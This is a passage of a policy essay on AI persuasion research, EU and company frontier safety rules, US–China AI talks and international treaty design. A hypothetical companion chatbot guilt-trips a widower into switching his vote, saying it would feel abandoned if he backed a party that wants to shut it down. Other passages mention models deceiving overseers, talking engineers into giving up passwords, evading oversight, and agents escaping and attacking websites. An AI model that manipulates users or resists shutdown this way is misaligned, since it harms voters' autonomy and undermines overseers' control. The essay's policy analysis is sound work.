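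Equal access to such a model would not remove the danger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that if every campaign relied on the same few AI systems, the companies that built them could decide which positions the systems argue for. But they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and that people might come away from the conversations better informed.

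### How AI beat debate champions

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, offers the best evidence that AI already out-persuades experts, at least in writing. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

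The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, because the best could win up to £1,000 and the debaters chose the ten proposals themselves. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
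| Professional canvassers with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but this could have been due to chance. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

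AI won largely because it wrote faster and at greater length. Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI typically wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The average number of claims in each group predicted persuasive effect very closely, but there were only 13 groups, and limiting the AI changed its speed and length as well as its number of claims.

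False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants were nearly unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information. Audiences would therefore give a company or campaign little reason to use accurate facts rather than invented ones.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, giving away part of a small bonus from a researcher is very different from changing one's vote.

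Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about beliefs, but much less so about decisions people make once. The effect of a campaign needs to last only until polling day, and that of a model trying to talk an engineer into giving it a password only a few minutes.

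The results may not carry over to everyone. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and few voters would sit through a 14-minute argument with a campaign's chatbot. Speech might also favour humans more than text does. Earlier experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that AI could shift voters' preferences and talk people into or out of conspiracy theories. Their own earlier research found that conversations dense with information changed attitudes best but were less effective at getting people to take political action.

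### How the frontier rules treat persuasion

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses manipulation by the most advanced models. It is a voluntary code that helps developers of models with systemic risk meet their binding duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep reducing it until it is. They must also write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)).

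Google added manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and severe harm is the likely result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to explain in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable.

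Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The framework treats manipulation only as misuse by people. If it covers a model that manipulates its overseers for its own ends, it does so under a separate level for models that can evade oversight. Google may also weigh what other companies have already released. If rival models are just as persuasive and less protected, releasing one more adds little risk, and by the evidence above, several companies' models may already be in that position.

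OpenAI went the other way. Its first framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, next to cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped it in April of that year. The company now tracks a capability closely only if it meets five tests:

| OpenAI's test | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible route to severe harm | Possibly, through a stolen election or a war |
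| Researchers can measure the capability | Yes, as the experiments show |
| The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in most cases |
| The harm was not achievable at that scale or cost with older tools | Partly, since propaganda is old but cheap, tireless advocates are new |
| The harm is immediate or impossible to repair | Usually not, since voters can change their minds |

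OpenAI published the tests but not how it scored persuasion on each one, and said only that persuasion did not meet them. The lock-in argument matters for the last test, because the harm would be impossible to repair if a ruler used persuasive AI to win power and then made sure that no later election could remove him. OpenAI's decision is reasonable for ordinary political persuasion but looks weaker for that case.

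OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now relies on a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The ban is part of the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 to make human agency one of five central values, but admitted that current models do not fully live up to it (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). The Preparedness Framework may change again, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

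One of the sharpest objections came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about catastrophic risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he said he was "definitely not okay with" the removal of persuasion and noted that it had not even become a research category. A rights advocate could make the same complaint.

OpenAI's framework still covers part of the danger under other names. Its research categories include a model's ability to deceive people to undermine its safeguards, and autonomous cyberattacks in which a model tricks people into helping. The company thus treats persuasion as a possible step towards losing control of AI, but the framework does not cover the effect of persuasive AI on voters.

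### A companion chatbot that steers a vote

Suppose a widower in an EU country talks every evening to a companion chatbot and considers it a friend. Before an election, he mentions that he supports a party that wants to restrict such chatbots. Over several weeks, the chatbot keeps bringing up that party's failings and writes that it would feel abandoned if he voted for people who wanted to shut it down. He votes for another party.

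The guilt it provokes is probably a manipulative technique under Article 5, even if the company never planned it. An authority would have to show that this pressure, rather than the arguments, changed his vote. Ballots are secret, so the evidence would be his testimony and the chat records. Records from thousands of users might reveal a pattern, and the clause covers effects on groups.

Significant harm would be the hardest condition to prove. The widower has lost neither money nor health, and voting for a lawful party is not an injury. But if 200,000 of the chatbot's users vote and it moves one in fifty of them from one leading party to the other, 4,000 people switch and the gap between the parties shifts by 8,000 votes. An authority could argue that this harmed the other voters or the public, but that argument seems to be untested.

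The frontier rules would put the burden on the developer. If the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models, the company that trained the model must be able to show the EU's AI Office that it assessed harmful manipulation and reduced the risk, whether or not anyone has complained. But the manipulation of one lonely voter is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, and a chatbot that runs on a small model is exempt from these duties.

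| | Article 5 | EU code of practice | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters | A forbidden technique and significant harm | Large-scale risk from a very capable model | Ability to change minds, with severe harm likely |
| Who must show what | The authority must prove every condition | The developer must show that it assessed and reduced the risk | Google must satisfy its own reviewers |
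| The widower's case | Covered only if steering a vote counts as harm | An example of a wider risk | Covered only as part of something much larger |
| Largest fine | 7 percent of turnover | 3 percent, for breach of the underlying duties | None |

Other parts of the AI Act help a little. Systems intended to influence how people vote count as high-risk, but those rules do not apply until December 2027, and the maker of a companion chatbot would deny that intent. Chatbots must also disclose that they are machines, but the widower already knew that, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

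Some versions of the case fall outside both sets of rules. If the chatbot had only given him many accurate facts quickly, Article 5 would probably not apply, even though the company had designed it to change his vote. An intelligence service that ran the chatbot could rely on the national security exception. The AI Act would also generally not apply if the model had persuaded one of the company's engineers during a test before release.

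### Whether one rule could serve both camps

The experiments suggest that the two camps are mostly worried about different things, so a win for one would not give the other what it wants. AI beat the debaters with a method that Article 5 allows, so even perfect enforcement of the ban would leave the most persuasive systems on the market. A weak chatbot that makes lonely people feel guilty could breach Article 5 while staying far below Google's threshold.

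A ban on superhuman persuasion would also be difficult to write. Commercial models already beat the human experts in text, so banning that ability would remove ordinary chatbots that people use to learn and work. Legislators could instead limit the speed and length of political chatbots' messages, since those limits removed AI's lead in the experiment. But the limited AI still matched a coached champion, and a campaign could run a hundred thousand copies of it at once.

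The two camps have more in common in the evidence they need. Google DeepMind (2026) ran a study in which some participants talked to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, some to a model without such instructions, and others to no AI at all. It measured how often the model attempted manipulation and whether the manipulation worked. The first measure is close to what an authority enforcing Article 5 needs, and a frontier threshold depends on the second. An independent laboratory that ran such tests could supply both, and rights advocates could use the results in complaints that they now have to build from individual stories.

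The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images includes a duty to build in reasonable safeguards before release, which neither existing rule on manipulation does. A similar clause could forbid releasing a chatbot without reasonable safeguards against covertly steering users' votes. A regulator could check compliance by testing the chatbot, without having to find the widower or prove that he was harmed. The clause would address hidden steering by a company's product, which concerns both camps. It would not stop a party from openly using a superhuman persuader to make its case, which would be hard to forbid without restricting political speech.

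## Whether surveillance bans would put agreement with China at risk

A ban on mass surveillance is harder to put into an international agreement than a ban on manipulation, because some of the governments that would have to sign carry out mass surveillance themselves. People who want a treaty on frontier AI worry most about China. Scher and colleagues call the United States and China "essential stakeholders" and write that an agreement has to accommodate both countries' strategic interests. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke uses seven months for the current American lead. If a surveillance clause kept China from signing, the treaty would lose most of its value.

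Surveillance bans could put agreement with China at risk only if a single agreement covers both surveillance and catastrophic risk, or if a government refuses to discuss one without the other. The EU didn't need China's consent to ban most live facial recognition by police, and that ban doesn't stop China from signing a limit on training runs.

### An invented negotiation

The table shows two imaginary states deciding whether to sign a ban on dangerous frontier AI, a ban on mass surveillance, or one treaty containing both. Each number shows how much better or worse off a state thinks a deal would leave it, compared with no deal. A state signs only if its total is above zero. The numbers are made up.

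| Deal on offer | State A | State B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier ban alone | +5 | +4 | Both sign |
| Surveillance ban alone | +2 | −6 | B refuses |
| Both bans in one treaty | +7 | −2 | B refuses |
| Both bans, if B scores the surveillance ban at −3 | +7 | +1 | Both sign |
| Both bans at the original scores, plus a trade concession worth 3 to B that costs A 1 | +6 | +1 | Both sign |

The first three rows illustrate the case against bundling. States A and B both want a frontier ban, but they end up without one because A insists on adding a surveillance ban that B strongly opposes. In the fourth row, only one number is different, and the combined treaty passes, including a surveillance ban that could not have passed alone.

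Even then, B would prefer the frontier ban alone, which is worth 4 to it, to the package, which is worth 1. It will offer to sign only the frontier ban. A would gain 5 by accepting and nothing if talks broke down, so its threat to walk out is hard to believe. A's parliament could make the threat credible by refusing to ratify one ban without the other, but that would risk losing the frontier ban.

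In all these rows, bundling helps only the surveillance ban, because the frontier ban would have passed anyway. Bundling helps the frontier ban when one state would reject that ban if it were offered alone. Suppose A leads the world in AI and scores the frontier ban at −1, while B scores the surveillance ban at −3. Each ban fails alone, but passing both leaves each state 1 point better off.

In a 1983 article, the negotiation scholar James Sebenius used the term "negotiation arithmetic" for reasoning about how adding or subtracting issues and parties affects a deal. Adding an issue can make a deal possible or wreck one that was within reach, and so can removing one. Whether a surveillance clause would wreck a treaty on frontier AI therefore depends on how much China would mind the clause, how much it wants the rest of the treaty, and what else is being negotiated.

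### Two bargains with the Soviet Union

Western governments have tried to tie human rights to other business with a rival superpower before, with opposite results.

In the Trade Act of 1974, the US Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on whether it let its citizens, especially Jews, emigrate freely. Moscow rejected the condition in January 1975 and abandoned its trade agreement with Washington. Emigration stayed well below its 1973 level for several years.

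Seven months later, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act along with 34 other states. The Act combined a promise to respect Europe's post-war borders, which Moscow badly wanted, with a promise to respect human rights, which Western governments wanted. Soviet dissidents soon formed a group to monitor compliance. The authorities jailed several of its members, but dissidents could now cite a commitment their government had signed.

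The Helsinki bargain offered Moscow a large benefit, and its human rights promises were general and not legally binding. The trade condition was specific, and a foreign legislature imposed it publicly. Helsinki is the more promising model for negotiators who want a surveillance clause in an AI treaty with China, though a clause weak enough for Beijing to sign might not protect anyone for years.

### What China has already accepted

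China has already endorsed a rule against mass surveillance. It was a member of UNESCO in November 2021, when member states adopted the Recommendation on AI ethics, which rejects mass surveillance and social scoring. China accepted this wording while running one of the world's largest networks of public cameras.

China's acceptance of the Recommendation shows less willingness to restrict surveillance than it seems to, because the text isn't binding and any government can maintain that its own cameras serve public security, not mass surveillance. But it does show that China doesn't refuse every text that mentions mass surveillance.

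China reacts differently when other governments single it out. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of abuses in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and kept the population under intense surveillance. That October, Western members of the UN Human Rights Council proposed a debate on the findings. China strongly opposed the proposal, even though a debate would have imposed no obligations, and the Council rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. On this evidence, China's objection to a surveillance clause would depend heavily on whether the clause stated a general principle, named a country, or let inspectors check compliance.

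China's domestic rules also suggest that it would probably accept a ban on intrusive commercial surveillance far more readily than a ban on state surveillance. Chinese regulations have restricted the use of facial recognition since June 2025. Organisations generally may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do, and nobody may install it in places such as hotel rooms and public toilets. The regulations leave the police plenty of room to use it. EU governments made a similar distinction between commercial and state surveillance in the AI Act.

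Chinese state media have also reported on proposals to ban surveillance. CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* listed mass surveillance and social scoring among the campaign's examples when the Global Call appeared in September 2025. But CGTN is a state broadcaster for foreign audiences, and the story came from the French news agency AFP. The report shows that editors did not consider the subject too sensitive to print abroad, but it is not an official position.

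Scientists who wanted Chinese and Western experts to agree left surveillance out. The consensus statement on red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety came out of a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. It proposed five red lines:

- AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval
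- AI systems unduly increasing their own power
- help with weapons of mass destruction
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious harm
- AI systems misleading their designers or regulators about the other four

The participants may have left surveillance out to protect the Chinese signatories, or because they had met to discuss extreme risks from advanced systems. The statement is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a list without surveillance, but nobody knows whether they could have agreed on one that included it.

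Official Chinese statements on AI tend to stress sovereignty and human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. This was an objection to interference by foreigners, so China could probably support a ban on cross-border manipulation while rejecting a ban on governments manipulating their own citizens. Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Financial Express, *US-China talks*), and he repeated the point in November (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

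### The US–China dialogue

The US and China now have their own talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to these during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that he wanted above all to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors".

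On 25 September, after Xi's return visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the fact sheet reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two countries agreed to hold them without settling on a name for the technology.

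The agenda that officials have described in public consists of dangers that neither government wants:

- Before the September summit, the two sides discussed AI agents that act outside anyone's control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).
- On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).
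- After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the remarks.

Surveillance, social scoring and the treatment of citizens do not appear in any of these accounts. This fits the theory that talks with China go better without these topics. But there is no sign that American officials proposed any of them and had to withdraw it, so the omission can't show how China would have responded.

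The results so far are also a long way from a frontier ban. The agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the meeting (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The principle is not entirely new either, since Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

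The details of the incident channel also need to be worked out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

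If McGuire is right, the invented table is too optimistic about the frontier ban. Both states in the table gain from the ban, whereas the real United States and China seem to doubt that they would. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. While Washington holds that view, a surveillance clause can hardly endanger a frontier ban that neither government is offering. The clause would matter once leaders wanted the ban and had begun to bargain over its terms.

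### Chips and tariffs

American limits on chip exports are another difficult subject for the talks. After the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told AFP that discussing them in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. In Sebenius's terms, he was recommending that negotiators take away an issue.

China and the US held their first AI dialogue inside their regular trade consultations, alongside talks on tariffs and plans for new boards on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Nobody has reported a swap of an AI concession for a tariff cut, but the same officials were working on both and could have offered one, so something like the trade concession in the table's last row is conceivable.

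The dispute over chips did not stop the AI talks either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department extended its chip limits to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, but its summary of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two sides could agree on other matters because those did not depend on settling the chip dispute.

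It is mildly reassuring for rights advocates that the AI talks have continued during a bitter argument over chips, since they could also continue during a campaign against surveillance at the UN or in national parliaments. However, chips are an economic and military matter, while a surveillance ban would challenge how the Communist Party governs, so Chinese leaders might take it more personally.

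### The United States could be the one that refuses

The American record, above all the dispute with Anthropic, doesn't support identifying the United States with State A, which scored the surveillance ban at +2 in the table. In that dispute, the Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting limits. Still, an administration that would not accept a ban on mass surveillance of Americans in a contract seems unlikely to accept one in a treaty that foreign governments could invoke.

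The United States did not join in adopting the UNESCO Recommendation either, because it was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, and in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. On paper, China has accepted more on this subject than the United States has.

Trump's objection goes well beyond surveillance. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said people have to watch it carefully. In September he was already reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Some American politicians want the opposite, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for a ban on artificial superintelligence. But for now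 the public American position is a bigger obstacle to a frontier treaty than anything China has said about surveillance.

Beijing risks little by publicly supporting human control while Washington refuses binding rules. According to a commentary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, China has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to shape many of the topics. China's real terms would become clear only if the United States made a serious offer.

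If both governments would consider a surveillance ban worse than no ban, neither would sponsor it in a two-party negotiation. Support would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the EU, which already has its own bans. A text that condemned state surveillance could then lose both of the countries it needs most, not just China.

### The price of leaving surveillance out

Rights advocates also object that if campaigners drop their call for a surveillance ban to keep a government in negotiations, they reward that government for having so much surveillance. A powerful state could stop others from raising its profiling of citizens, while a small state would still face criticism for the same practice. Other governments might conclude that they can safely expand surveillance as long as someone needs their agreement. The people under surveillance would bear the consequences of the compromise without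 having any say in it.

Catastrophic-risk advocates can reply that arms control treaties have left out domestic repression for decades. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences did not mention political prisoners, who had as much reason as anyone to want to avoid a nuclear war. Leaving a practice out of one treaty doesn't endorse it, provided governments and campaigners keep objecting to it elsewhere.

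Including a clause that a government plans to ignore could also weaken the rest of the treaty. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's AI, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He argues that a treaty which leaves states too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. A ban on domestic surveillance would reach far into a state's internal affairs. If China signed and then broke it, the other members would have to either tolerate the breach, which would make the limits on frontier AI look optional too, or suspend a treaty that might be preventing a catastrophe.

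A narrower clause that forbids the treaty's inspectors from collecting data on the general public might avoid this problem. In China, it would mainly restrict foreign inspectors, so Beijing might well welcome it, but it would not limit China's own surveillance.

Campaigners also have a tactical reason not to drop the demand for a surveillance ban before negotiations begin. State B in the table would lose 6 from a ban, so it should be willing to make a concession to have it removed, perhaps by accepting stricter inspections of its laboratories. If campaigners have already dropped the demand, B avoids that loss without conceding anything. The demand helps in bargaining only if B thinks the ban might really happen, which at present would require a powerful government to support it. Surveillance disappeared from the Global Call's list of shared concerns before any treaty negotiations had opened,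 and there is no public sign that China gave anything in return.

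## Whether one international instrument can hold both

Negotiators who want both kinds of ban could write a single treaty, a framework treaty with optional parts, two separate treaties, or a political declaration that leaves binding rules for later. The choice affects which states join. It also affects enforcement, because checking a laboratory is very different from checking a police force.

### Laboratories and police forces

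A capability ban would apply to perhaps a few dozen companies, because few can train a frontier model. One international agency could employ specialists to test their models, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs nuclear inspectors.

A ban on mass surveillance would bind far more organizations than red lines against catastrophic AI risk would. The United States alone has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and any of them could misuse face-matching software that it owns lawfully. Foreign inspectors could not visit them all, and an agency that passed an inspection could misuse the software the next day. Enforcement would therefore depend on people who notice the misuse and complain, journalists who can publish the story, and courts that can rule against the government.

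In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police tracked him down, apparently using facial recognition, and a court fined him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Courts can therefore limit surveillance without any AI treaty. But the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, had expelled Russia the year before, so Glukhin had little prospect of redress. Complaints and courts work worst in the countries where surveillance is most oppressive, but an inspector can count the chips in a data centre even in a country without a free press.

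The four designs handle this difference in different ways.

| Design | Who could join | What outsiders could check | If one part stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty with both lists | Only states that accept both | Laboratories directly, police and employers mostly through national reports | Everything waits |
| Framework with optional protocols | Most states, each choosing its protocols | Whatever each protocol provides for | Other protocols can go ahead |
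| Two treaties | A different group for each | Laboratories under one, national regulators' work under the other | The other treaty can go ahead |
| Declaration first | Any government, and companies too | Nothing, unless signatories volunteer it | Signatories keep their promises or they don't |

### One treaty with both lists

A single treaty can ban both the development and the use of the same thing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to make or use chemical weapons, and one agency inspects the factories. An AI treaty could likewise forbid people to use AI to build biological weapons and forbid companies to release models that would help. Police cameras are unrelated to biological weapons, so a treaty covering both would need separate inspectors and separate experts to interpret it.

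The two lists also need different exit rules. Finke recommends that limits on frontier AI run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when developers could safely do more. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a frontier data centre in about that time. About 70 percent of the 86 agreements he cites for comparison require longer notice.

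A ban on mass surveillance should be hard to leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving, the UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded that states could not withdraw. If one treaty held both the bans on surveillance and manipulation and the red lines against catastrophic risk, a government that left because a rival was catching up in AI would also escape its promises on surveillance. Drafters could write separate exit clauses for the two lists, but the result would be close to two treaties.

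### A framework with optional protocols

In a framework treaty, states agree on common principles and then add protocols, which are supplementary treaties on particular subjects. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works this way. It now has five protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two. The United States accepted two in 1995 and the other three, including the ban on blinding lasers, in 2009. China and Russia are also members, but none of the three countries joined the separate treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

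An AI framework could establish shared definitions, a common format for incident reports and a small staff, with one protocol on dangerous capabilities and another on surveillance. China could join the first protocol and stay out of the second. Even if states had to accept at least two protocols, China could still avoid the one on surveillance if there were a third on, say, cyberattacks.

Members of the weapons convention decide by consensus, so one objector can block a new protocol. They failed to agree on one for cluster munitions in 2011. Their talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute reported in September 2026 that ministers and UN officials were still urging states to open treaty negotiations. An AI framework with the same voting rule could end up with no protocol on either surveillance and manipulation or catastrophic risk.

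The ozone treaties are a better model for limits on frontier AI. States agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and on the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987. Two-thirds of the protocol's members can vote to tighten those limits for everyone without new ratifications, if majorities of both richer and poorer members agree. This would suit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require the limit on training to fall every year. But few parliaments would want a foreign majority to decide for them whether to ban emotion recognition in schools.

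### Two separate treaties

Governments split a weapons ban in two around 1970. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had covered both chemical and biological warfare, but in the late 1960s Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which seemed easier to agree on. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to keep the subjects together but gave way in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention followed a year later. Its members promised in Article IX to continue negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons.

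The Chemical Weapons Convention took another 21 years. In the meantime, no treaty forbade Iraq from developing the gas it used in the 1980s. But the chemical treaty is stronger than the earlier biological one because it has inspectors, which the biological treaty still lacks.

For AI, governments have already written part of a rights treaty.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

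The Council of Europe (2024) text comes closest to a use ban in Article 16(4), which requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that studied police facial recognition and decided that it was compatible would have met this obligation. The clause covers only uses, so it does not require parties to consider banning a capability.

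The convention also leaves governments a good deal of freedom elsewhere. According to the official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations, and a state may be able to comply through laws it already has. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the chapters, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

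Several exclusions matter for the two agendas:

- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. It would not have to report on them either.
- **Defence.** The convention does not cover it at all.
- **Unreleased systems.** Research and development fall outside the convention unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

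An intelligence service that profiles every citizen could therefore rely on the first exclusion, and on a similar one in the EU's AI Act. The third exclusion leaves out most of what happens in a frontier laboratory. The convention might still cover an escape like the one at OpenAI if the agents had attacked a hospital, but it was not written to prevent escapes.

The preamble deals with surveillance more directly than the articles. A December 2023 Council of Europe draft included several alternative wordings in brackets, one of which condemned the "documented and ongoing" use of AI for repression "by some States", often with tools from private companies. The final preamble opposes the use of AI for repressive purposes, including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, but does not mention states or their suppliers. Even without China in the talks, governments that share a commitment to human rights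 softened a sentence with no legal force of its own.

The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

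Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, but for now it works mainly as a signal, and governments that sign can take credit without changing much at home. The analysis adds that ratifying takes more work than signing, and that some governments may be wary of the conference of parties that would start work once the convention was in force. The conference could interpret the convention and gradually set common expectations, but it would not be a court or impose penalties.

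China could not simply join the convention, because once it is in force, the Council of Europe can invite a state that did not help negotiate it only if every party agrees. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-European participants were Latin American countries and the rest were rich ones. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia.

The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so the parties could add a protocol that bans particular kinds of surveillance. A protocol that set red lines on capabilities that could cause catastrophe would fit badly, because the explanatory report rules out regulating AI technologies "as such".

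### What governments have declared so far

Among recent texts on frontier AI, the closest to the fourth design is a declaration that nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026 at France's initiative. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. One advantage of a declaration is that companies can sign it, since they cannot normally become parties to a treaty.

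The signatories promised three things:

- **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive.
- **Accountability.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
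- **Warning.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers who report "systemic risks".

The declaration bans neither uses nor capabilities. The shutdown commitment comes closest to a ban, but it requires a developer to have an off switch without specifying when to use it. The text does not mention surveillance, social scoring, manipulation or human rights, so an employee who discovered her company was helping a government spy on protesters could not be sure that the whistleblower channel covered her report.

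France and Britain signed this declaration, although they had not endorsed the milder call that Finland and Norway launched in September, which the declaration cites as groundwork. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

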